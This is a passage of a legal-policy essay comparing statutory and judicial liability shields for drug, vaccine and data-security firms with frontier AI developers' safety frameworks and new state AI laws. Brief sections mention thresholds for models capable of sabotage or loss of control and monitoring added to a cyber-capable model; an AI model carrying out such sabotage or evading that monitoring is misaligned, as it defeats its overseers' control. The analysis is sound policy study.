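Other patients sued the brand-name maker over generic pills it did not make. A California appeals court allowed such a claim in *Conte v. Wyeth* (2008), another metoclopramide case. Elizabeth Conte had taken only the generic, but the court reasoned that Wyeth could foresee doctors relying on its label when they prescribed either version. The Eighth Circuit rejected a similar claim in Mensing's case the next year. *Allocating Liability for Deficient Warnings* (2011) contrasts the two approaches.

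The California Supreme Court went further in *T.H. v. Novartis* (2017). In 2007, a pregnant woman took generic terbutaline, an asthma drug, to prevent early labor, and her twins allegedly suffered brain damage as a result. The justices agreed that a brand-name maker owes a duty of care to people who take the generic, because it controls the wording of the warning. A narrower majority held that Novartis could be liable for a deficient label from its time as the brand-name maker, even though it had sold its rights to the brand-name version in 2001, six years before the injury.

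The highest court in Massachusetts took a middle position in *Rafferty v. Merck* (2018). Brian Rafferty said that generic finasteride, a prostate drug, had caused sexual side effects that continued after he stopped taking it. The court did not let him sue Merck, the brand-name maker, for ordinary negligence, but it held that people who took a generic could sue a brand-name maker for recklessly disregarding a risk of death or serious injury.

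Many courts reject this kind of liability, including the high courts of Iowa and West Virginia. Alabama's supreme court accepted it in 2014, but the legislature reversed the ruling the next year.

The argument for *T.H.* is that the brand-name company wrote the warning and could have changed it. But the company would pay for injuries from drugs its competitors sold, possibly after losing most of the market to them. The suppliers who abandoned implant makers in the 1990s also faced potential liability out of proportion to what they earned. Liability for generics could likewise encourage brand-name makers to leave the market sooner, though under *T.H.* they would remain liable for warnings they had already neglected.

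### Who looks for new dangers?

Brand-name makers often stop selling a drug once generics arrive. According to the consumer group Public Citizen (2013), for example, the maker of the acne drug Accutane stopped selling it in 2009, citing the cost of injury lawsuits and competition from generics. Generic versions stayed on the market.

Estimates of how many drugs are sold only as generics differ because they measure different things. Scholars who filed a brief in *Mensing*, quoted in another Public Citizen document, found that 1,062 (about 44%) of the 2,438 drugs available as generics had no brand-name version on the market. They counted each combination of ingredient, strength and delivery route separately. A trade association's figure for 2009 was 32%, but that was a share of all drug molecules, including those with no generic version. Public Citizen's own list had 434 formulations that the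 brand-name maker had stopped selling while a generic remained. On any of these counts, hundreds of products have no brand-name maker to update the label.

Serious warnings also tend to come late. Zieve (2014), in *Testimony of Allison M. Zieve*, cites a study by Jean Lester and colleagues, some of them FDA staff, of label changes made in 2010. The median boxed warning came 10 years after the drug's approval, and the median new contraindication (a circumstance in which doctors should not use the drug) came after 13 years. Public Citizen, where Zieve worked, identified 53 drugs that received a boxed warning between January 2008 and March 2013, after a generic had entered the market.

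That count probably overstates how often new dangers emerge, because a boxed warning may only give more prominence to a danger already on the label. Metoclopramide's label, for example, had mentioned tardive dyskinesia for 24 years before the drug's 2009 boxed warning, which Public Citizen describes as the result of a discovery by doctors. The FDA told the Supreme Court in *Mensing* that new information about drugs in long use "appears infrequently."

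It is also unclear how much drug warnings depend on the makers. In Lester's study, manufacturers initiated 58% of the safety changes overall and 78% of the changes to the section on side effects, but the FDA initiated 84% of the boxed warnings. The agency seems to catch many of the worst problems itself, though it still relies on companies for much of its information.

After *Mensing*, federal law still requires generic makers to report serious and unexpected side effects to the FDA within 15 days and to investigate them promptly. But the protection they receive rests on a label they have little reason to improve. A generic maker that notices a pattern in the reports gains little by pressing for a better warning, since it cannot add one itself and patients cannot sue it for staying silent. The brand-name maker can strengthen the warning, but it has less and less reason to spend money on a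 drug it hardly sells.

None of these figures shows that generic makers became less careful after 2011. Lester's data are from the year before *Mensing*, when patients could still sue in much of the country. Zieve also cites a 2012 study by Duke and colleagues that found frequent inconsistencies between brand-name and generic safety labels, but inconsistencies alone do not show whether the ruling made labels worse. We would need to know how often generic makers asked for new warnings before and after the decision. If the companies were right that no generic maker was known to have done so before 2011, liability had done little to prompt such requests. Sotomayor's warning that the ruling would weaken safety monitoring is plausible but unconfirmed.

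AI developers resemble Wyeth more than they do PLIVA, because they can rewrite their own frameworks. A company that deploys someone else's model would be closer to a generic maker if a law protected it for following the original developer's framework.

### The FDA's abandoned rule

Public Citizen asked the FDA in August 2011 to let generic makers strengthen their own warnings, and the agency proposed a rule allowing this in November 2013 (Federal Register, 2013). Generic labels could have differed temporarily from the brand-name label while the FDA reviewed a change. The proposal also clarified when other generic makers would have to match the result of that review. Because generic makers could then have acted independently, the rule would probably have removed the basis for *Mensing* in many future cases.

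A paper sponsored by the generic drug industry predicted that the rule would cost up to $4 billion a year, mostly through legal exposure and compliance. By comparison, generic makers sold about $66 billion of drugs in 2009. The rule never took effect, so nobody can check the estimate against actual costs.

Zieve replied that generic makers had faced lawsuits until 2011 and had still grown enormously. This is good evidence that liability would not have destroyed the industry, although the new rule might have exposed it to more suits. She also noted that the cost per prescription had not fallen after *Mensing*. That is weaker evidence, because many other things affect drug prices and companies may keep what they save.

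Drug makers and others in the health system also worried that doctors would face several different labels for the same drug, and that generic makers lacked the data to judge new risks. Zieve thought conflicting warnings would be rare and brief. She answered the fear that companies would warn too much by quoting an FDA policy official, who said that companies usually wanted "to minimize the risk information." This is an official's experience rather than a count, but the justices in *Levine* had less evidence than that.

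RAPS's *Pharmaceutical Trade Groups Propose Overhaul* describes an alternative proposed by trade groups for brand-name and generic makers. A company could ask for an expedited review of a possible danger, and the FDA would gather the data and decide whether the label should change. This would have kept the labels uniform and drawn on evidence from several companies. It would also have kept generic makers from changing labels on their own, which probably would have preserved their protection under *Mensing*.

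The Los Angeles Times' *New warning rule for users of generic drugs is left in limbo* (2016) reported that the proposed rule was still unresolved in July 2016. The FDA withdrew it in December 2018. The agency's *Withdrawal of Proposed Rule on Supplemental Applications Proposing Labeling Changes* (2018) cited "significant potential downsides" and limited resources, but did not estimate the injuries the rule might have prevented or the costs it might have imposed. The agency's leaders mentioned the industry's arguments about liability and higher prices in a statement quoted in DCAT's *FDA Withdraws Proposed Rule in Efforts to Modernize Generic Drug Labels*.

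The FDA said it would look for other ways to update old labels, beginning with cancer drugs. In 2020 Congress gave the agency a process for requiring updates to some generic labels after the brand-name drug has left the market. Generic makers must still seek a correction when they learn that a label has become inaccurate, but enforcing that duty is up to the FDA rather than the patients who relied on the label.

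## Protection granted by statute: Michigan drugs, childhood vaccines and Ohio data security

Judges decided most of the protection that drug and device makers now have, often by interpreting federal laws that contained little about lawsuits. In three other laws, legislators wrote the protection themselves. Michigan gave makers of FDA-approved drugs near-total immunity in 1995 and repealed it in 2023. Congress protected vaccine makers in 1986 and set up a fund for people their vaccines injure. In 2018 Ohio gave companies that write and follow their own security programs a defense against data-breach suits. Of the three, Ohio's law is the closest to protecting AI developers for following their own frameworks.

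### Michigan's immunity for approved drugs

Before 1995, Michigan followed the default rule that regulatory compliance is only evidence in a product liability suit. A law passed that year made compliance conclusive for drugs. A maker or seller was not liable if the FDA had approved the drug as safe and effective and the drug and its label matched that approval when they left the company's control. According to the Michigan Legislature's *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate* (2024), supporters argued that lawsuits took money from research, discouraged the development of newer and safer drugs, and raised insurance premiums. Opponents pointed out that product liability suits were already declining.

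The protection did not cover drugs sold after the FDA had withdrawn approval or ordered them off the market. A company also lost it by bribing an FDA official over the approval, or by intentionally withholding or misrepresenting information it had to give the agency. In that last case, the patient also had to show that the FDA would have refused or withdrawn approval if it had known the truth. An honest company that carelessly failed to look for a danger kept its immunity.

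Patients who had taken fen-phen and related diet drugs challenged the law under Michigan's constitution, which does not let the legislature hand its lawmaking power to someone else. In *Tamara Taylor v. Gate Pharmaceuticals* (2003), Justice Clifford Taylor wrote for the Michigan Supreme Court that the legislature had not done so. He reasoned that the FDA judges drugs for its own reasons and that Michigan had merely attached a legal consequence to the result, as a law on polling hours relies on the official time.

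Taylor also quoted a warning from Don LeDuc, a law school dean, that courts must distinguish laws that refer to an outside standard from laws that let private parties make the standard. This distinction could be a problem for a state law that protects a company for following its own document. A developer that writes a safety framework knowing it will be a defense in court isn't acting for independent reasons in the way the FDA was.

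### The fraud exception

The exception for deceiving the FDA proved nearly useless to patients in Michigan's federal courts. The main case was *Julia Garcia v. Wyeth-Ayerst Laboratories*, which the Sixth Circuit decided in 2004. Garcia took Duract, a Wyeth painkiller, for neck and shoulder pain in 1997, the year the FDA approved it. Her liver failed and she needed a transplant. Wyeth later withdrew the drug.

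The judges relied on *Buckman*, which blocks suits for defrauding the FDA. They held that a state court could not decide whether Wyeth had deceived or bribed the agency, so a patient could use the exceptions only if the federal government had already found fraud or bribery. Garcia had no such finding, and the trial judge had seen no evidence of either.

The judges then had to decide whether the immunity could stand when its exceptions barely worked. They thought Michigan's legislators would have preferred this to having no immunity at all. They may be right, but the law the legislators passed withdrew protection from a company that deceived the FDA, and after *Garcia* a patient with good evidence of deception could still lose. The Michigan Legislature's account of the repeal includes testimony that federal agencies are reluctant to pursue such cases, because a fraud conviction would shut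 a manufacturer out of Medicare and Medicaid.

The Second Circuit disagreed in 2006, in a case involving Michigan residents who said they had been harmed by Rezulin, a diabetes drug linked to liver damage. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that deceiving the FDA had been the whole claim in *Buckman*, whereas these patients had ordinary claims over the drug's design and warnings. Fraud came up only because they were trying to defeat the company's immunity defense, so Michigan had not created a new kind of lawsuit.

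The federal government supported the drug makers in the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioners*. Chief Justice Roberts did not take part in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Warner-Lambert Co. v. Kent* (2008), and the other justices divided equally, which left both rulings in place. Whether a Michigan patient could use the exception then depended on which federal court heard the case.

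Texas had a weaker law than Michigan's, a rebuttable presumption that a drug maker is not liable for failing to warn if the FDA approved the warnings. Christopher Lofton took Motrin for a fever in 2000 and died of toxic epidermal necrolysis, the skin reaction that Karen Bartlett survived. His family tried to rebut the presumption by showing that the maker had withheld information from the FDA. In *Lofton v. McNeil Consumer & Specialty Pharmaceuticals*, Chief Judge Edith Jones (2012) followed the Sixth Circuit and ruled against them. She had a better reason to defer to the FDA than the court in *Garcia* did, because the agency had considered the same accusation and found no evidence for it. But her ruling also closed one of the main ways to rebut the presumption, making it harder to overcome than the word "rebuttable" suggests.

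Another patient tried to defeat the immunity without using the fraud exception. In *Marsh v. Genentech* (2012, reproduced by FindLaw), she argued that the maker of Raptiva, a psoriasis drug, had not complied with the conditions of its approval because it failed to send the FDA updated safety information after the drug went on sale. The trial judge dismissed the case and the Sixth Circuit agreed. A patient therefore could not defeat the immunity by showing that a company had kept new evidence from the FDA, even though the immunity relied on the FDA's judgment.

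Most states with such laws offered less protection than Michigan. The defense lawyer who blogs as Bexis (2007) listed New Jersey, which presumes that an FDA-approved warning is adequate, and Arizona, which limits only punitive damages.

### Vioxx and the repeal

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. Merck withdrew it in 2004 after its own research showed that the drug doubled the risk of heart attack and stroke, according to Legal News (2011), and later paid $4.85 billion to settle most of the resulting lawsuits.

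Democrats who wanted to repeal the immunity said it would shut Michigan residents out of that settlement, which was only partly true. Insurance Journal (2007) reported that more than 1,000 of them could take part because they had sued in New Jersey, Merck's home state, where a judge had not dismissed their cases. They had little choice but to accept the offer, because the New Jersey Supreme Court had ruled 5–2 earlier that year, in a case about the acne drug Accutane, that Michigan's immunity also applied to Michigan residents who sued in New Jersey. People who had not sued before Merck announced the settlement could not join it, and some of them had probably not sued because Michigan law made a suit look pointless.

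In 2008 Michigan's attorney general sued Merck to recover more than $20 million that the state's Medicaid program had spent on Vioxx, alleging that the company had known about the drug's heart risk since 2000 and concealed it. In *Attorney General v Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp*, Judge Henry Saad (2011) held that the immunity barred the state's claim. The immunity covered suits over injury to a person or "damage to property," and Saad counted money spent on a misrepresented drug as damaged property. An earlier panel had used the same reasoning against a consumer who had not been injured and mostly wanted a refund.

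The Michigan Supreme Court voted 4–3 not to hear the state's appeal. Justice Marilyn Kelly objected that a suit over wasted money is not a product liability case, which seems the more natural reading. Judges continued to extend the immunity. In 2020 they used it to dismiss opioid claims by the attorney general and Monroe County, including the county's claims of fraudulent marketing. Michigan still received money later through national opioid settlements.

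An earlier edition of the Michigan Legislature's *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate* counted at least 19 bills since 1999 to change or repeal the immunity. The House passed two, but the Senate acted on neither. Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed a repeal on December 7, 2023, and it took effect on February 13, 2024. Senator Jeff Irwin, the bill's sponsor, said in the Michigan Governor's Office's *Whitmer Signs Bipartisan Bill to Hold Drug Companies Accountable* (2023) that Michigan had been the only state to keep its residents from seeking justice. The Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Celebrates Bill Signing for Drug Immunity Repeal* (2023) described the aim as an even playing field rather than a flood of lawsuits. Supporters also told legislators that lawsuits bring dangers to the FDA's attention, much as Stevens had argued in *Levine*.

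The repeal doesn't help people whose claims arose before it took effect. In October 2024 a federal judge in Illinois applied the old law and dismissed a Michigan woman's suit, according to Reed Smith's *Michigan Repeal Of Product Liability Protection Is Not Retroactive* (2024). Reed Smith, a law firm that defends drug companies, credits the immunity with ending hundreds of claims.

Drug makers in Michigan also kept some protection. The Michigan Legislature's *Act No. 285* (2023) keeps a general rule that courts presume a product's maker is not liable if the part that caused the harm met a relevant government standard or had a safety agency's approval. Opponents of the repeal had suggested a rebuttable presumption for approved drugs as a compromise, and this rule appears to provide one already. Compliance with industry standards counts only as evidence, so a safety framework that a company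 wrote for itself could hardly count for more.

There is little evidence that Michigan benefited from the immunity. Companies sell the same drug with the same label throughout the country, so immunity in one state has little effect on their research budgets, and there is no obvious reason it would lower prices there. Pfizer announced in 2007 that it would close its large research center in Ann Arbor, but it was cutting costs across the company, so the closure is weak evidence of the immunity's effect. The immunity probably didn't make drugs noticeably more dangerous either, because the companies selling them nationwide still had to worry about juries in the other 49 states.

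### The vaccine act and Bruesewitz

In 1986 Congress faced a more urgent problem, a surge of lawsuits over DTP, the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Parents blamed the vaccine for seizures and brain damage. Justice Scalia later recounted that manufacturers had faced nine such suits between 1978 and 1981 and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American makers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual DTP sales, and its production problems in 1984 led to shortages.

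Under the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, an injured person must first apply to a federal compensation program. The applicant doesn't have to prove anyone was careless. If the injury is on an official table and began within the listed time after the shot, the program presumes the vaccine caused it. For other injuries, the applicant has to prove the cause. Officials called special masters decide the cases in the Court of Federal Claims. The program pays for medical care and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. It usually also pays the lawyers of losing applicants who had a reasonable case. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents.

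People unhappy with the result can still sue the manufacturer, but the Act limits what they can win. They can sue over a badly made batch. Warnings that met FDA requirements are presumed adequate, unless the company committed fraud or wrongfully withheld information. A similar rule applies to punitive damages. A clause of the Act quoted in SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* (2011) also bars liability for side effects that were "unavoidable" even though the maker prepared the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings.

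*Supreme Court Decides Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (Faegre Drinker, 2011) describes a case in which the Supreme Court had to decide what "unavoidable" meant. Hannah Bruesewitz developed a seizure disorder and developmental delays after receiving Lederle's DTP vaccine at six months old. The program rejected her claim, and her parents then sued, arguing that a safer design would have avoided the injury.

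The Congressional Research Service's *The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act and Preemption* reports that the plaintiffs lost 6–2. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, noted that the clause mentions preparation and warnings but not design. He concluded that any side effect of a properly made vaccine with proper warnings is unavoidable, even if another design would have been safer. Justice Sotomayor dissented, arguing that nobody would then be responsible for making sure companies kept improving their vaccines, because the FDA checks whether a vaccine is safe and effective, not whether it is the safest one feasible. Scalia thought federal research and monitoring could keep vaccines improving.

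The text can support either reading. But Scalia could point out that Congress had given injured people another source of compensation when it limited their suits, an argument that was missing from *Riegel*.

### What the fund paid, and what happened to vaccines

Robert Malone, a physician and fierce critic of vaccine makers' protection, quotes totals for the federal vaccine injury compensation program in *Congress Gave Big Pharma Immunity. Vaccine Victims Got the Bill* (2026). The figures come from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which runs the program. Since 1988 the program has decided 25,652 petitions and compensated 12,588 (49%), for a total of roughly $5.5 billion. That is about $440,000 per compensated petition, though the total may include lawyers' fees.

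The 49% is low partly because the program dismissed more than 5,000 petitions that blamed vaccines for autism. More recently, Heather Pearlman (2025), in *Report from the Department of Justice*, counted 1,713 petitions decided between mid-June 2024 and the end of November 2025, of which 1,452, or about 85%, brought compensation. The government had conceded 592 of those. About half of the compensated cases were settlements, which don't establish that the vaccine caused the injury. Although the Act is named for childhood vaccines, adults filed 94% of the new petitions in this period.

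Compensated injuries are rare compared with the number of shots. HRSA's *National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program Monthly Statistics Report* (2026) lists 129.7 million doses of DTaP, the successor to DTP, distributed from 2006 to 2024, and 193 compensated petitions, or about one for every 670,000 doses. This ratio isn't an injury rate, because some injured people never apply and some settlements involve injuries with other causes.

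There is decent evidence that liability hurt supply before the Act, when two of three companies had left the market and the last one faced claims far larger than its sales. Like the suppliers that stopped selling to implant makers, these companies had little to gain by staying. But several childhood vaccines ran short again in the early 2000s, after the Act, for reasons that had more to do with production and the small number of makers than with liability.

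The evidence on safety is ambiguous. DTaP causes fewer fevers and seizures than DTP, and American infants began receiving it in the 1990s, when manufacturers already had the Act's protection. So companies can improve a vaccine without the threat of design suits, at least when public health officials want the new version. But Japan had been using vaccines of this type since 1981, and nobody knows whether ordinary liability would have brought them to American infants sooner. DTaP's protection against whooping cough also fades faster than DTP's.

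The Act also requires doctors and manufacturers to report certain injuries after vaccination, and these reports go into a public database. In 1999 they helped reveal that a new rotavirus vaccine could cause a bowel obstruction, and its maker withdrew it about a year after approval. In contrast, the device reports that the FDA did not disclose helped conceal risks.

Makers of COVID-19 vaccines are also protected from tort claims, but compensation is weaker than it is for childhood vaccines. A 2005 law on public health emergencies sends injury claims to a separate no-fault program, which Malone says has compensated fewer than one in a hundred of the claims it has decided. Applicants have only a year to file and cannot appeal to a court.

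### Ohio's Data Protection Act

Ohio's law, which took effect in November 2018, gives companies an affirmative defense against tort claims alleging that poor security caused a data breach. The defense is available to a company that created, maintained and followed a written cybersecurity program.

The company writes the program, but the program must "reasonably conform" to an outside standard on the statute's list. The list includes frameworks from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, controls from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, and a family of international standards. Hospitals, banks and some other regulated companies can instead rely on the federal security rules that already apply to them. When a listed standard is revised, companies have a year to conform to the new version.

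Suppose a chain of gyms promises in its security program that every employee will use a two-step login, and a hacker steals members' records through an account without one. The defense probably fails because the chain did not follow its own program. Now suppose the program never mentioned two-step logins and the chain followed it perfectly. The members can still argue that a program without this precaution does not reasonably conform to the NIST framework. If the law required only that the chain follow its own program, they could not make that argument, and leaving out the precaution would have helped the chain in court.

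The outside standard still leaves companies a lot of discretion. NIST's main cybersecurity framework describes results, such as controlling who can log in, and lets each organization choose its methods. Ohio also lets a company adjust its program to its size, its resources, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of better tools. No agency reviews the program before a breach. A court would probably need experts to decide whether a particular program was good enough, which would make the dispute much like an ordinary negligence case.

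The defense also covers only tort claims, so the gym members might still sue for breach of contract over a promise to protect their records. Companies without a program are no worse off than before, because the legislators stated that they were not creating a minimum standard.

Several states have copied parts of the idea:

- Utah passed an affirmative defense in 2021. A company loses it if it knew about a threat, failed to act within a reasonable time and then suffered a breach because of that threat. But a company can also qualify by meeting a general list of practices in the statute, such as training staff and assessing risks, without matching any of the named frameworks.
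- Connecticut, also in 2021, protected companies only from punitive damages, and not if they were grossly negligent.
- Iowa passed a law close to Ohio's in 2023.
- Texas protected businesses with fewer than 250 employees from punitive damages in 2025, with easier requirements for the smallest.

Florida's legislature passed a broader bill in 2024, but Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed it over concern that it would encourage companies to do the minimum.

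No company seems to have won a published ruling with the Ohio defense. Most data-breach suits settle, or judges dismiss them early because the victims cannot show a concrete loss. A company that uses the defense also has to show the plaintiffs its security records, which may be embarrassing after a breach. The defense may still lower settlements, or persuade some companies to adopt a security program sooner. But Ohio doesn't require companies to file their programs with the state, so it is very difficult to count how many wrote one because of the law, let alone tell whether those companies had fewer breaches.

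### What the public received in exchange

Michigan's immunity statute required almost nothing new of drug companies, which already needed FDA approval to sell their products and had to be truthful with the agency. Its supporters promised more research and affordable drugs, but the statute didn't commit any company to either.

Ohio made a better bargain, at least in theory, because its law gives companies a reason to follow NIST's standards, which many had no general duty to follow. Customers as a group benefit from better security, but a customer whose records are stolen anyway receives no compensation if the company's defense succeeds. That is easier to accept when the usual loss is a few hours spent replacing a bank card than when it is $5 million of spoiled stock.

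Of the three statutes, only the vaccine act provides a fund for people whose claims it bars. It also steadied the supply of vaccines, which protect even people who never take them, after manufacturers had shown they would leave the market. An AI bill that borrows Ohio's design without its outside standard, or the vaccine act's protection without its fund, would omit the benefit intended for the public.

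## How AI developers write, change and check their frameworks

Ohio's data-security defense lets a court compare a company's program with a standard that someone else wrote. Frontier AI developers have no outside standard that specific. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cites two general standards on managing AI risk, but neither defines how dangerous a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards, so each company has decided that for itself.

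### What the frameworks cover

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four thresholds. Two are about chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons, and the higher one if it can replace the few experts who can design new ones. The third threshold applies to models with enough access and skill to commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely. The fourth applies to models that could do the work of Anthropic's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

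OpenAI has two documents. The main one, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and a model can reach a High or a Critical level in each. OpenAI published the second, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It also covers nuclear and radiological weapons, loss of control over a model, and manipulation such as election interference. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers similar risks. In April the company added a lower set of thresholds for harm it considers significant but not severe.

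These documents are mostly about disasters. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework uses lower thresholds that match California's law, which are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. Both contain little about losses as small as the $5 million of stock that the warehouse owner lost. The owner could still argue that a safeguard meant to prevent a catastrophe would also have prevented the smaller accident.

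Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold takes a lot of judgment. OpenAI describes its decision as a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence," and Google DeepMind accepts that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis." In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of the thresholds for AI research. Anthropic (2026) admitted on its policy updates page that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like."

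Developers have a good reason for this flexibility, because models improve quickly and a fixed test can soon become useless. But it makes a framework hard to use as a legal standard. If a company must add a safeguard once it concludes that a model is dangerous, a court that asks only whether the company followed its framework may have little to check beyond whether the company reached a conclusion.

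### Who decides, and who can change the rules

At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether a release can go ahead. The officer also interprets the company's safety policy when its meaning is unclear. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board, must also approve a release if the case for it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks. The chief executive and the officer propose amendments to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

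OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders "can approve or reject" under the supervision of a board committee. OpenAI's legal department manages updates to the Frontier Governance Framework and presents important ones to the committee. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to an "appropriate governance function" without naming the people or committee involved. The Substack analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new governance section thin but considers the update an improvement overall.

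Google DeepMind also takes competitors into account. If similarly capable models are already public and have few safeguards, it may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. That can be true, since a criminal who can already get help from one model gains little from another. But this reasoning also lets a company justify weak precautions by pointing to weak precautions across the industry, which is close to the argument that Learned Hand rejected in the tugboat case.

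A developer may be able to depart from a commitment without waiving it. Anthropic commits to keeping its safeguards in line with the descriptions in its regular risk reports, or else to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations." It publishes those reports every three to six months, so it could relax a safeguard in March, disclose this in July, and have followed its policy throughout. This rule is sensible for a company that wants to be candid about changing its mind, but it would be very easy to meet as a condition for protection from tort claims.

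### Revisions and the reasons for them

OpenAI replaced the first version of its Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025. It had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium risk," Fortune (2025) reported. Under the new version, it could release a High-risk model with adequate safeguards. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the change was smaller than it sounds. OpenAI also stopped testing for the risk of mass persuasion before release. It explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that safety would increasingly depend on real-world safeguards and that it wanted a sharper focus on specific risks. Some safety experts praised the clearer categories, while others were worried by the changes.

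OpenAI restored manipulation to its list of risks a year later, in its Frontier Governance Framework, probably because the EU's code of practice covers it. But OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and still prefers to monitor for manipulation after release, so the EU's code has changed OpenAI's list of risks more than it has changed the company's testing.

Anthropic has published nine versions of its safety policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The revision of May 14, 2025 consisted only of a footnote, which excluded sophisticated insiders from the people Anthropic had to protect its models against under its ASL-3 security standard. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard. Anthropic said it made the change because few employees could steal a model and the dangers it had in mind did not depend much on theft. That may be right,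 but the timing shows that a developer can adjust a requirement just before having to meet it.

The rewrite of February 24, 2026 went much further. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to follow those recommendations if other developers don't. Anthropic reasons that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

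This is a serious argument about policy, and Anthropic kept some firm commitments. For instance, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. But a tort court would ask whether the company took reasonable care toward the person it injured, and a competitor's carelessness is usually a weak defense.

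Revisions can also make a framework stricter. In April 2026 Google DeepMind raised the recommended level of security for several kinds of dangerous model, to better protect them from insiders and well-resourced criminals. That same month Anthropic gave its trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report. A law that protected developers for following their frameworks would have to specify which version counts, such as the one in force when the model was released or when the injury happened.

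### Whether developers kept to their own text

The clearest evidence of noncompliance comes from Anthropic, which reported in October 2024 that it had fallen short of its policy several times in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and in one area Anthropic did not design the tests to establish the safety margin the policy required.

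Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk, and a three-day delay sounds minor. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the fixed margin with a looser requirement, having concluded that "we needed to incorporate more flexibility into our policies." Rushed tests may well be worse than late ones, but if an outsider had set the rules, Anthropic would have had to persuade the outsider to relax them.

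In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had violated its own framework, and therefore California law, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the relevant wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project thought OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

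Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, because that party could have been clearer. A legislature that protects developers for following their own safety frameworks could adopt the same rule, since developers would otherwise benefit from writing vaguely.

The best evidence that a framework can restrain its author also comes from OpenAI. On August 7, 2026, the company determined that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It held back parts of the work and added monitoring that used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and concluded that its safeguards were sufficient. It released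 the model two days later. Delay costs money, so the framework probably mattered, though OpenAI was also responding to a serious accident that July. Even so, OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and approved the result itself.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

Three states now give developers' safety frameworks some legal force. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December on the condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendment became law in March 2026. Illinois enacted SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of their requirements apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

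Such a developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it sets thresholds, assesses catastrophic risk, chooses safeguards, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. In Illinois, a developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The table draws mainly on Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*.

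| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
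| Required outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Who seeks penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

None of these states requires an official to approve the substance of a framework. The FDA could have refused premarket approval for Medtronic's catheter, but a state official who finds a framework inadequate cannot keep the model off the market for that reason. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that California's law requires developers to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" of their choice, communicate honestly about it and not violate it.

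New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act that required reasonable safety protocols and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). That version would have let the state challenge a weak framework even if the company had followed it perfectly. An amendment then brought the law close to California's. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, consider the remaining differences minor but meaningful.

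A $1 million penalty is only 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest developer that has to publish a framework. Companies may worry more about publicity and an investigation.

The state laws also don't give injured people a new way to sue over a framework. The California Legislature's *SB 53* provides for penalties "to be enforced by the Attorney General," and New York also leaves penalties to its attorney general. Illinois "expressly disclaims any private right of action," according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A private right of action would let someone sue for a violation of the statute itself. Without one, the warehouse owner can still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

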